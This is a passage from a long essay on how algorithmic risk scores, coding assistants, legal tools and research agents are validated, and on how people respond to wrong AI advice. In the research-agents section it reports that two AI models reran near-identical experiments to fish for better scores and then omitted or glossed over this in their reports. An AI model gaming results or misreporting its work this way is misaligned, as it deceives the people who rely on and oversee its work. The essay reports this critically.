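Unlike COMPAS, PATTERN has a public scoring guide, so anyone can recalculate a score. One example is a 28-year-old man with a high school diploma, no violence in his record, no misconduct in prison, five criminal history points, and a drug problem for which he hasn't completed treatment. On the general reoffending scale, he gets 28 points for his age and 16 for his criminal history, and loses 2 for the diploma. His total of 42 puts him at medium risk, which starts at 40. A parenting course would take off 3 points and move him to low risk.

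The first required review of PATTERN, in January 2021, found discrepancies in how the tool's items had been scored, coded and specified. They came to light during an independent review of the data and code used to build it. The Bureau corrected the scoring typos on its forms, but the Justice Department had to reconstruct the tool to correct the weights. It formally adopted the new version in April 2022, more than two years after PATTERN came into use. The review found the problems fairly quickly, but prisoners waited more than another year for the full correction.

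The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covered 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. The tool's area under the curve was between 0.745 and 0.776, depending on the scale and the length of follow-up, which is respectable for this kind of prediction. But outcomes differed between groups with the same rating. The table below, calculated from the review's counts, shows the share of men who were rearrested or returned to federal custody within two years.

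| General risk level | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 26% | 23% | 24% | 47% |
| Medium | 55% | 46% | 50% | 72% |
| High | 73% | 67% | 69% | 81% |

Native American men rated low were about as likely to be rearrested or returned to custody as Black men rated medium, but only the men rated low could earn the extra credits. The National Institute of Justice also found that, among people with equal scores, PATTERN overpredicted general reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. The problem therefore goes beyond the mathematical conflict in the Florida dispute, where a rating could correspond to the same reoffending rate for every group and still produce unequal errors.

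Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, and some of the differences may come from policing. The Bureau has been working with the University of California, Berkeley, on using reconvictions instead, but it was not clear when those data would be available. The Justice Department changed the cut-offs between risk levels, which reduced the tool's racial impact, but GAO reported in January 2026 that the biases persisted. Overprediction had worsened for Black men and women and eased for Hispanic men. A duty to validate can expose a problem like this every year even when no one has a solution.

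The four reviews also validated PATTERN without tracking its accuracy in use. They all studied people released before the Bureau started using it, with scores reconstructed from old records. The next group to be studied would be the first to include people who had received PATTERN scores in prison. In January 2026, GAO still listed the August 2024 review as the latest, although the law calls for one every year.

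### Seven years of wrong scores in the Netherlands

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and courts on defendants and offenders, for example on whether treatment or a ban from certain places would reduce the risk of another crime. In 2018 it began using OxRec, an algorithm developed at Oxford University that uses 13 characteristics, including age, sex and drug use, to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend within two years. Staff must complete it in every advisory case. They can depart from the result if they give reasons, and the judge can reject their advice.

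In February 2026 the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), or "risky use of algorithms." It found that the service had never applied OxRec correctly. Its software had contained three faults since 2018:

- It swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, which made the estimates too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else.
- It treated people who had spent less than six months in detention as non-prisoners. Because of the first fault, they then got the prisoners' formula, which was the right one.
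- It used a weight of 0.512 for drug problems in predicting general reoffending, when the published figure was 0.571.

The service had also changed the model in ways that made its predictions less accurate. The software treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, so it underestimated the risk of people who had it. To avoid using ethnicity directly, the service removed the question about migration background. But it then gave every person 30.75% of the weight for having one, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners in the developers' data.

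The inspectorate ran the calculation on the possible combinations of answers, with and without the faults and other changes. For general reoffending, about 21% of results were in the wrong risk category, 14% too low and 7% too high. For violent reoffending, about 6% were. These figures come from simulations, not case files, and some combinations of answers are much more common than others, so the rates in real cases may differ. If real cases resembled the simulated ones, about 9,000 of the 43,500 uses each year would have produced the wrong category for general reoffending.

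Nobody knows how many sentences this affected. The inspectorate found references to OxRec in 97 published judgments, but courts publish only some of their rulings, and it didn't examine how the scores had influenced the advice or the sentences. Underestimating the risk could have led to too little supervision of someone dangerous, and overestimating it to needless restrictions.

The errors lasted seven years even though OxRec had two advantages over COMPAS. Its formula was public, and its developer had validated it on Dutch offenders before the service adopted it. The validation study gave an area under the curve of 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden. It also found the predictions too high, so the developer lowered them for everyone. But the service introduced the errors in its own software, and nobody adequately tested whether the software's results matched the published formula. Someone could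 have found the swapped formulas by working out a few invented cases by hand.

Later validation might have exposed the problem, but the service didn't do any. No single person or body was responsible for its algorithms, and its expertise was spread across three organisations. Staff would have struggled to notice the problem because they often didn't learn whether the people they had assessed went on to reoffend, and the software didn't display OxRec's weights. They heard in a training podcast that their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. They entered their own conclusion immediately after seeing OxRec's result, and agreed with it in 78% of cases.

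PATTERN's errors were discovered about a year after it went into use, and OxRec's after seven years. In both cases, the errors emerged when someone outside the team running the tool examined the code. The law required a review of PATTERN by a set date, but two cases are too few to prove that this duty led to the earlier discovery.

The inspectorate told the probation service about its first findings in July 2025. It thought the service should correct the faults as soon as possible or else suspend OxRec, although the service warned that a suspension would seriously disrupt its work. The service later paused the tool, with the agreement of prosecutors, the courts and the prison service, and plans to bring it back once it has made all the improvements. It is also examining whether OxRec discriminates. A law professor had warned in 2020 that the tool's neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity,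 but for five years the service took no steps to measure or prevent this.

The service believed OxRec wasn't AI because the algorithm doesn't keep learning while in use, so it had done nothing to prepare for the EU's AI Act. The inspectorate disagreed, since the act doesn't require an AI system to keep learning. It classed OxRec as a high-risk system that must meet most of the act's requirements by August 2030. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use the case in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* to explore where traditional statistics ends and AI begins.

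The service also uses three scores for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, and staff agree with those even more often, in 82% of cases. The service has never validated any of the three itself. Other researchers tested one on Dutch offenders, using data from 1995 to 2002, but the service had no evidence that anyone had tested the other two in the Netherlands. The inspectorate doesn't consider these scores AI, because people wrote their rules instead of deriving them from data, so in its view the act doesn't require anyone to test them.

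## Who checks the accuracy of coding and research assistants?

A recidivism score predicts one outcome with one formula, so anyone with the right records can test it. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are harder to test because the same product may draft a court filing and repair a payroll program. No regulator certifies their accuracy at either task. The companies that sell these assistants test them constantly before release, but their contracts leave checking the actual work to users.

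### What users agree to

Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), individual users of Claude agree that they should not rely on its output "without independently confirming" that it is accurate. They also accept that an answer may be wrong even if its detail makes it look right. Anthropic gives no warranty of accuracy and caps its liability at $100 or six months of the user's fees, whichever is greater.

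OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) similarly say that an individual user "must evaluate Output for accuracy" before using or sharing it, and can recover at most $100 or a year's fees. OpenAI makes business customers "solely responsible" for checking output. It also forbids individuals to use output about a person for decisions that could materially affect that person, such as decisions about credit, jobs or medical care. A recruiter who ranked applicants with a personal ChatGPT account would therefore be breaking the contract, but the applicants probably wouldn't find out.

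These clauses impose a kind of evaluation duty, but only for one output at a time. A programmer who checks a piece of code learns whether that piece works. To learn how often such code fails, someone has to look at many cases, and the vendor is far better placed to do that than any customer. (Whether the clauses would protect a vendor in court is a separate question, and judges have not always accepted them.)

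The same companies advertise performance in precise figures. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it led with a record score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that the model sometimes cheats. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on a demanding coding benchmark, the best result in its comparison. These claims are consistent with the terms, because a model can hold a record and still make many mistakes. But the companies give customers only a general warning about those mistakes, not a comparable figure.

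### Why a benchmark score isn't an error rate

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its results can differ a lot from the error rate in use, which is the share of outputs that turn out wrong for the people who rely on them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Benchmark instructions also tend to be much more complete than a real request, which might be a single line typed by a busy programmer. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, specifies how the program must treat unusual inputs, which features to leave out, and how much faster than the original it has to run.

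METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has compared automated tests with human review of AI-written code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software problems that counts a solution as correct if it passes automated tests. METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, review 296 AI-written solutions without being told who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected solutions had poor style, but others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

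Maintainers are not perfectly consistent either. They accepted only 68% of the human-written solutions in the sample, although the projects had merged all of them, and METR adjusted its estimate for this. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each model had one attempt with no chance to respond to criticism. Later models probably do better. The study's main lesson is that the result depends on how solutions are judged. Sonnet 4.5 could solve half of the problems that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by automated tests, but half of those that take about 8 minutes when judged by maintainers.

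Few companies publish anything close to an error rate in use. OpenAI did so for factual errors when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It tested the model on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and found at least one major factual error in about 12% of the standard version's answers, down from about 21% for an older model. The figure is useful, but it comes from a launch test rather than ongoing tracking, and it doesn't measure how often the model's code fails. No major vendor appears to publish a continuing error rate for its coding assistant.

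Outside evaluators sometimes see evidence they can't publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access to evidence about how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

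### Would a maintainer merge it?

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' judgment into a benchmark. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argued that existing tests had already shown that models can write correct code, and that the open question was whether they write good code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version, released in October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours per task. They also wrote the grading criteria. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and the other criteria earn partial credit.

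The new version puts more weight on thoroughness. Suppose a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a parallel part. A careful programmer would fix both, not just the reported one. Cognition added criteria like this because some solutions appear to satisfy the request but leave serious faults behind, so correctness was evidently less settled than it had seemed in June.

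Scores fell for every model that Cognition compared across the two versions:

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

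The share of solutions that passed every blocking criterion must be at least as high as the 45.5% score, and was probably higher, because a solution can pass them all and still lose points. The score therefore doesn't measure how many of the changes maintainers would merge. The tasks are also deliberately hard, so the failure rate on everyday work could be far lower.

The row for SWE-2 shows how little one benchmark score can tell a buyer. In *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), published on 10 September, Cognition advertised the model as within a few points of GPT-6 Astra at a quarter of the cost. The gap was 3.3 points on the benchmark Cognition used then, but 18.9 points on its own updated benchmark less than seven weeks later. The September claim was accurate, and Cognition published the later result even though it was unflattering. But a company that chose SWE-2 in September because it seemed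 nearly as good as Astra could not have foreseen the second figure.

A vendor that grades its competitors also has a conflict of interest. On its *FrontierCode 1.1* page, Epoch AI rates that version "Not enough info". Artificial Analysis now includes its own implementation of FrontierCode 2.0 in its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each, so buyers no longer have to depend on Cognition's runs alone.

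Security flaws are harder for a user to notice than broken features, because insecure code usually works. In 2025 Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning software, gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks and found a known type of security flaw in 45% of the results. Veracode chose tasks that gave the models an opportunity to write insecure code, so the figure doesn't measure how often flaws occur in ordinary programming, and those models are now old. People make such mistakes too. While preparing FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition found a vulnerability in code that a project had already merged. Cognition's reference solutions differ from the ones the projects accepted in 80% of the tasks.

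### Legal research and invented citations

Legal research tools come with stronger promises than general assistants. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters connect theirs to large databases of real cases, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. In *Hallucination-Free?*, published in the peer-reviewed Journal of Empirical Legal Studies in 2025, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested the tools with about 200 questions and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the answers, depending on the tool.

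The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it. By this definition, a tool can hallucinate even if every case it cites exists. When a question falsely assumed that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage ruling, one tool accepted the premise and added further errors.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests, based on how customers use the product, had found about 90% accuracy. Both figures could be right, because the researchers deliberately included difficult questions and false premises, while the company's questions may have been more typical. An outsider can't tell without seeing the company's questions and its definition of an accurate answer. The researchers ran their tests in 2024, so neither figure describes the current products.

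Invented citations in court filings are the best-known errors of general assistants. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, and had logged more than 500 by the end of 2025. The database leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly, so the total can't be read as an error rate.

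Almost anyone with a legal database can spot an invented case in a minute. Finding out that a real case doesn't support the claim it is cited for takes much longer, because someone has to read the case. A tool that cites only real cases eliminates the errors that are easiest to catch, and may make lawyers more confident in the citations that remain.

### Research agents that write up their own results

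AI agents can now run whole research projects and write the final report. In 2026, two groups tested how far a reader could trust the result and found rather different problems.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But Sol's method also made training slower, and some of its gain came from running almost the same experiment repeatedly, so that chance would produce a better score. After Epoch AI corrected for both, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

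The models' reports obscured much of this. Fable 5 described its repeated runs in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report left them out. Both models also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect or borrowed from earlier work. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an AI's research carefully, which makes delegating the research less useful. Two newer models, which had probably learned of the human method in training, scored better but still didn't match it.

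In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions behind two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 worth of access to the model. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

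The agents did all of the engineering. They rented and repaired computers, ran hundreds of experiments and provided code that reproduced every result. Their failures were in judgment. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal workings and, when they failed, concluded that no such method would work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents dropped their more impressive early claims when the evidence went against them. So even an honest report can mislead a reader who assumes its conclusion follows from its experiments.

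The evidence is limited because there were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model doesn't fully explain the failures.

Kirgis and colleagues also had other AI systems review the drafts, which would be a much cheaper way to check. These reviews included many of the problems that the human experts later considered decisive, but buried them among minor complaints. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but this doesn't show good judgment, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. One of the external tools recommended accepting early drafts.

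The human reviewers were unusually well qualified because they had spent months on the same questions, yet their reviews still took days. A customer who uses a research agent normally has no such reviewer, since anyone who had already answered the question wouldn't need the agent.

### What checking costs

Suppose a programming task takes 60 minutes by hand, and instructing an assistant to do it takes 5 minutes. If the result is wrong, the programmer discards it and does the task by hand. If checking catches every error, the average time is 5 minutes, plus the time spent checking, plus 60 minutes multiplied by the error rate.

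| Error rate | Average time if checking takes 10 minutes | Average time if checking takes 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 5% | 18 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 1% | 16 minutes | 56 minutes |

An assistant that is wrong fairly often still saves a programmer a lot of time if its output is quick to check. If checking takes nearly as long as the task, even a much better assistant saves little time unless the programmer checks less.

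Whether that is sensible depends on the error rate. Suppose that checking takes 50 minutes and that an error nobody catches takes ten hours to repair later. At an error rate of 20%, using the assistant without checking takes 125 minutes on average, including repairs, so the programmer should do the task by hand. At 5%, it takes 35 minutes, which is faster than either checking or working by hand. In this example, using the assistant and checking everything, as the terms of use require, is not the fastest option at any error rate. But if a missed error takes 100 hours to repair, checking is fastest for error rates between about 1% and 8%. A programmer who doesn't know the error rate can't tell which option is fastest.

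People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Screen recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

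The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, and METR now thinks that result is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and new recruits finished them 4% faster. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero.

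The true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them by hand. One said he or she avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR has since piloted a design that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. Their task was to make a program run faster, so much of the checking could be done with a timer. Even if today's tools make developers faster, the gap in the first trial between how fast developers thought they were and how fast they were measured to be is still a good reason to distrust their own estimates.

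Checking also takes up other people's time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 companies up to March 2026 to compare those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After companies adopted coding agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But reviews took longer, drew more comments, and more often ended in a request for revisions. The number of finished pieces of work rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviewing the code may therefore take a colleague much of the time that the agent saves the programmer.

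### When the assistant has already acted

"Suggestion" was an accurate word when a coding assistant proposed the next line and the programmer pressed a key to accept it, but a coding agent can edit dozens of files, install software, run commands and send data to other systems. In the agents' research projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, no person saw most of the agents' decisions. The human experts could accept or reject only the finished paper.

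Anthropic's earlier consumer terms had a clause on "Reliance on Outputs". The current version covers "Outputs and Actions", where actions include manipulating software and interacting with other systems on the user's behalf. Users accept responsibility for all actions and accept that these may not work as they intended.

The user's duty to check works less well for actions than for outputs. A person can confirm that a paragraph is accurate before sending it. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, checking afterwards reveals the mistake but doesn't undo it. To check in time, the user would have to approve each command before it ran, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Many agents can ask for this permission, though users tend to approve most requests. If the user switches the requests off, the agent acts first and reports afterwards, which is level 7. The contract assigns responsibility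 the same way in both cases, although in the second the user has no chance to stop a particular action.

Some actions are easy to reverse. Programmers normally keep earlier versions of their code, so they can discard a bad edit, and they can run an agent on an isolated copy of a system. With those precautions, an edit is still much like a suggestion, unlike an email, a payment or a change to a live database.

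### The vendors' case

Vendors have a reasonable case for leaving validation to their customers. A sepsis model has one purpose, so a hospital can check its alerts against which patients developed sepsis. A general assistant may be asked for a wedding speech, a tax calculation or a change to a company's private code, and its accuracy depends on the task, the instructions and the documents it can read. No vendor could test every combination, and an average over all of them would be of little use to someone with one particular job. The customer knows what the output is for and how much harm a mistake could do. New models also come out every few months, so a thorough study might describe a product that few people still use.

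There isn't always a right answer to measure accuracy against. In METR's study, maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. A vendor that published an error rate for code would have to decide whose standard to apply. It would also need to examine customers' code, which many companies would refuse to share.

These points count against a duty to validate every possible use, but they are less persuasive for the uses that vendors advertise. A company that markets a programming assistant has chosen a specific use and has usually published several scores for it. Testing ordinary work to a demanding standard is also possible, though it takes effort. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.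 At 40 hours for each of 132 tasks, a benchmark like FrontierCode 2.0 would take its developers more than 5,000 hours to write. Cognition was willing to pay for work on that scale to compare models before customers use them, but no law or contract requires it to find out how often Devin's changes fail afterwards.

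## Do people catch the errors in AI advice?

The case for exempting advisory systems from evaluation depends on a competent person noticing wrong advice and discarding it. Researchers can test this by giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. A fair test also includes correct advice, because someone who rejected every suggestion would avoid every error but get nothing from the system.

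### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six fictitious patients. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors got the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six patients.

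Doctors who received only sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed advice in half their cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Since the second group received sound advice in the other half, the loss on the cases with flawed advice was probably nearer 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have done alone.

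Advice can also mislead by leaving something out. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment, published in July 2026, in which ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

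The tool's false alarms did less damage. When it marked something suspicious in a healthy woman, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% without AI. Every reader did the unaided round first, so something other than the AI may have changed between rounds, though a second look at the same images would more likely help than hurt. The researchers also chose a set with many missed cancers, so the fall in sensitivity applies to cancers the AI misses, not to screening as a whole.

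Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's advice doesn't seem to protect people much from its errors. In a European Radiology study covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, radiologists who saw deliberately wrong advice at the start followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they read the image before seeing the advice, they abandoned a correct reading in 61 of 180 (34%). The least experienced readers followed the initial advice in 42% of cases and the most experienced in 30%.

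Studies that count only wrong diagnoses may understate the AI's influence. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees in breast imaging changed the patient's treatment plan to match a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had already classified correctly.

Other experiments are more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists did worse by adopting a wrong AI output in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The rate is this low mainly because the AI was wrong in only 120 observations. The pathologists were misled by a tenth of those errors, which is still better than the radiologists did.

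Doctors can also do much better than the advice they get. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with complicated sepsis (*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, 2026). Five experts had rated every possible choice beforehand. A doctor who always followed the AI's recommendations would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. Doctors who saw a single recommendation chose one 56.3% of the time, and doctors without AI did so 47.1% of the time, though the difference between these two groups could be due to chance.

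The AI did influence the doctors, who chose exactly the treatment it recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for doctors who couldn't see the recommendation. Bad recommendations influenced their choices about as much as good ones. But when the recommendation was bad, they also tended to choose a plan one step away from it, such as a little less fluid, and these plans were often better. One doctor wrote that they thought about the patient for longer because it felt as if someone were watching.

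In an earlier test on the records of 6,928 patients, the same model's recommendations came out better than the treating doctors' decisions. The advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case, where doctors most want help. A hospital that saw only the overall result would not have known this.

People may also be more willing to challenge a machine than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked mammograms that either an AI or another person had read first. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the AI had made the error. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had set.

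### The earlier experiments

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical figures. In the study, 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

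*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures don't carry over directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated. Experiments like this also tend to include far more errors than a good tool would make. It isn't clear which way that distorts the results, though frequent errors might make people check more carefully than they would with a tool that is nearly always right.

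Later in 2023, JAMA published a larger trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, gives the main results. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Without AI, they identified the cause of a patient's respiratory failure about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

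### Do explanations help?

People who can see the reasons for a suggestion ought to find it easier to spot a bad one. The FDA relies on this idea when it exempts software that lets doctors review the basis for its suggestions. Several of the experiments tested this idea.

Jabbour's team showed half of the clinicians a heatmap, which marks the areas of the X-ray the model relied on. When the model was biased, the heatmap often highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density. Healthcare Dive reported how much the heatmaps helped, and the European Radiology study also used them.

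In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 advice: a bare diagnosis, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications.

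*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how 46 dermatology doctors used AI answers that cited sources. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

| Explanation | What happened when the advice was wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|
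| Heatmap on a chest X-ray | Clinicians regained 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, which could be chance | Healthcare Dive |
| Heatmap for radiologists | They followed the advice in 18% of cases, down from 36% | AuntMinnieEurope |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Radiologists followed the diagnosis in 30% of cases, against 25–31% with no explanation | Spitzer and colleagues |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | Radiologists followed the top one in 63–80% of cases | Spitzer and colleagues |
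| Citations that seemed to support the answer | Doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, against 2 of 25 when no citation seemed to support it | Chanda and colleagues |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, the best result of the three formats. But the table shows they accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as radiologists who saw no reasoning. Their advantage seems to come partly from accepting correct diagnoses more readily and partly from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis.

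The result for lists casts some doubt on the FDA's distinction between offering options and giving a single directive. So does the sepsis experiment, in which doctors who saw two or three options chose an optimal treatment 47.9% of the time, no better than the 56.3% of those who saw one recommendation. Two experiments aren't conclusive, but neither supports the idea that a list leaves a doctor's judgment more independent.

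Citations helped on the whole. The dermatology doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The figures for misleading citations are small, and they don't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind, because a doctor who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been too ready to see support in its sources. But they show that a doctor can check the sources, as the terms of use for AI assistants recommend, and become more confident in a wrong answer.

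Telling people how reliable the advice is may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial tested the two cues together, so the benchmark figure may have contributed little.

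### Judges and risk scores

Studies of judges have the advantage of covering real decisions. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Release without money bail became the default for people at low or moderate risk, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it.

In a 2018 evaluation, the economist and legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that about 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without money bail if judges had followed the recommendations. In practice, about 29% were. Releases rose slightly after the law took effect, but judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new offences also rose. The economist Alex Albright later found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants.

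Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for certain non-violent felonies, mainly to help them keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that judges responded to the scores, giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

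Part of the explanation is that the judges were weighing blame as well as risk. Young defendants get high scores because young people reoffend more, but judges tended to be lenient with them, in line with a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who overrode a score for this reason didn't necessarily think it was wrong, so an office that counted overrides to find faults in the tool would misread them.

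A randomised trial can separate a score's influence from the judge's own opinion. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly provided or withheld a pretrial risk score in 1,891 cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that providing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The judge's choice between cash bail and release on a signature differed from the tool's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge couldn't see the score, and about 25% when the judge could.

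The judge agreed with the recommendation about 75% of the time when it was shown, but would have agreed about 70% of the time without seeing it. Someone who knew only the 75% could easily have concluded that the score determined the decision in most cases. The figures for VioGén and the Dutch probation service have the same weakness, since nobody recorded what their staff would have decided alone.

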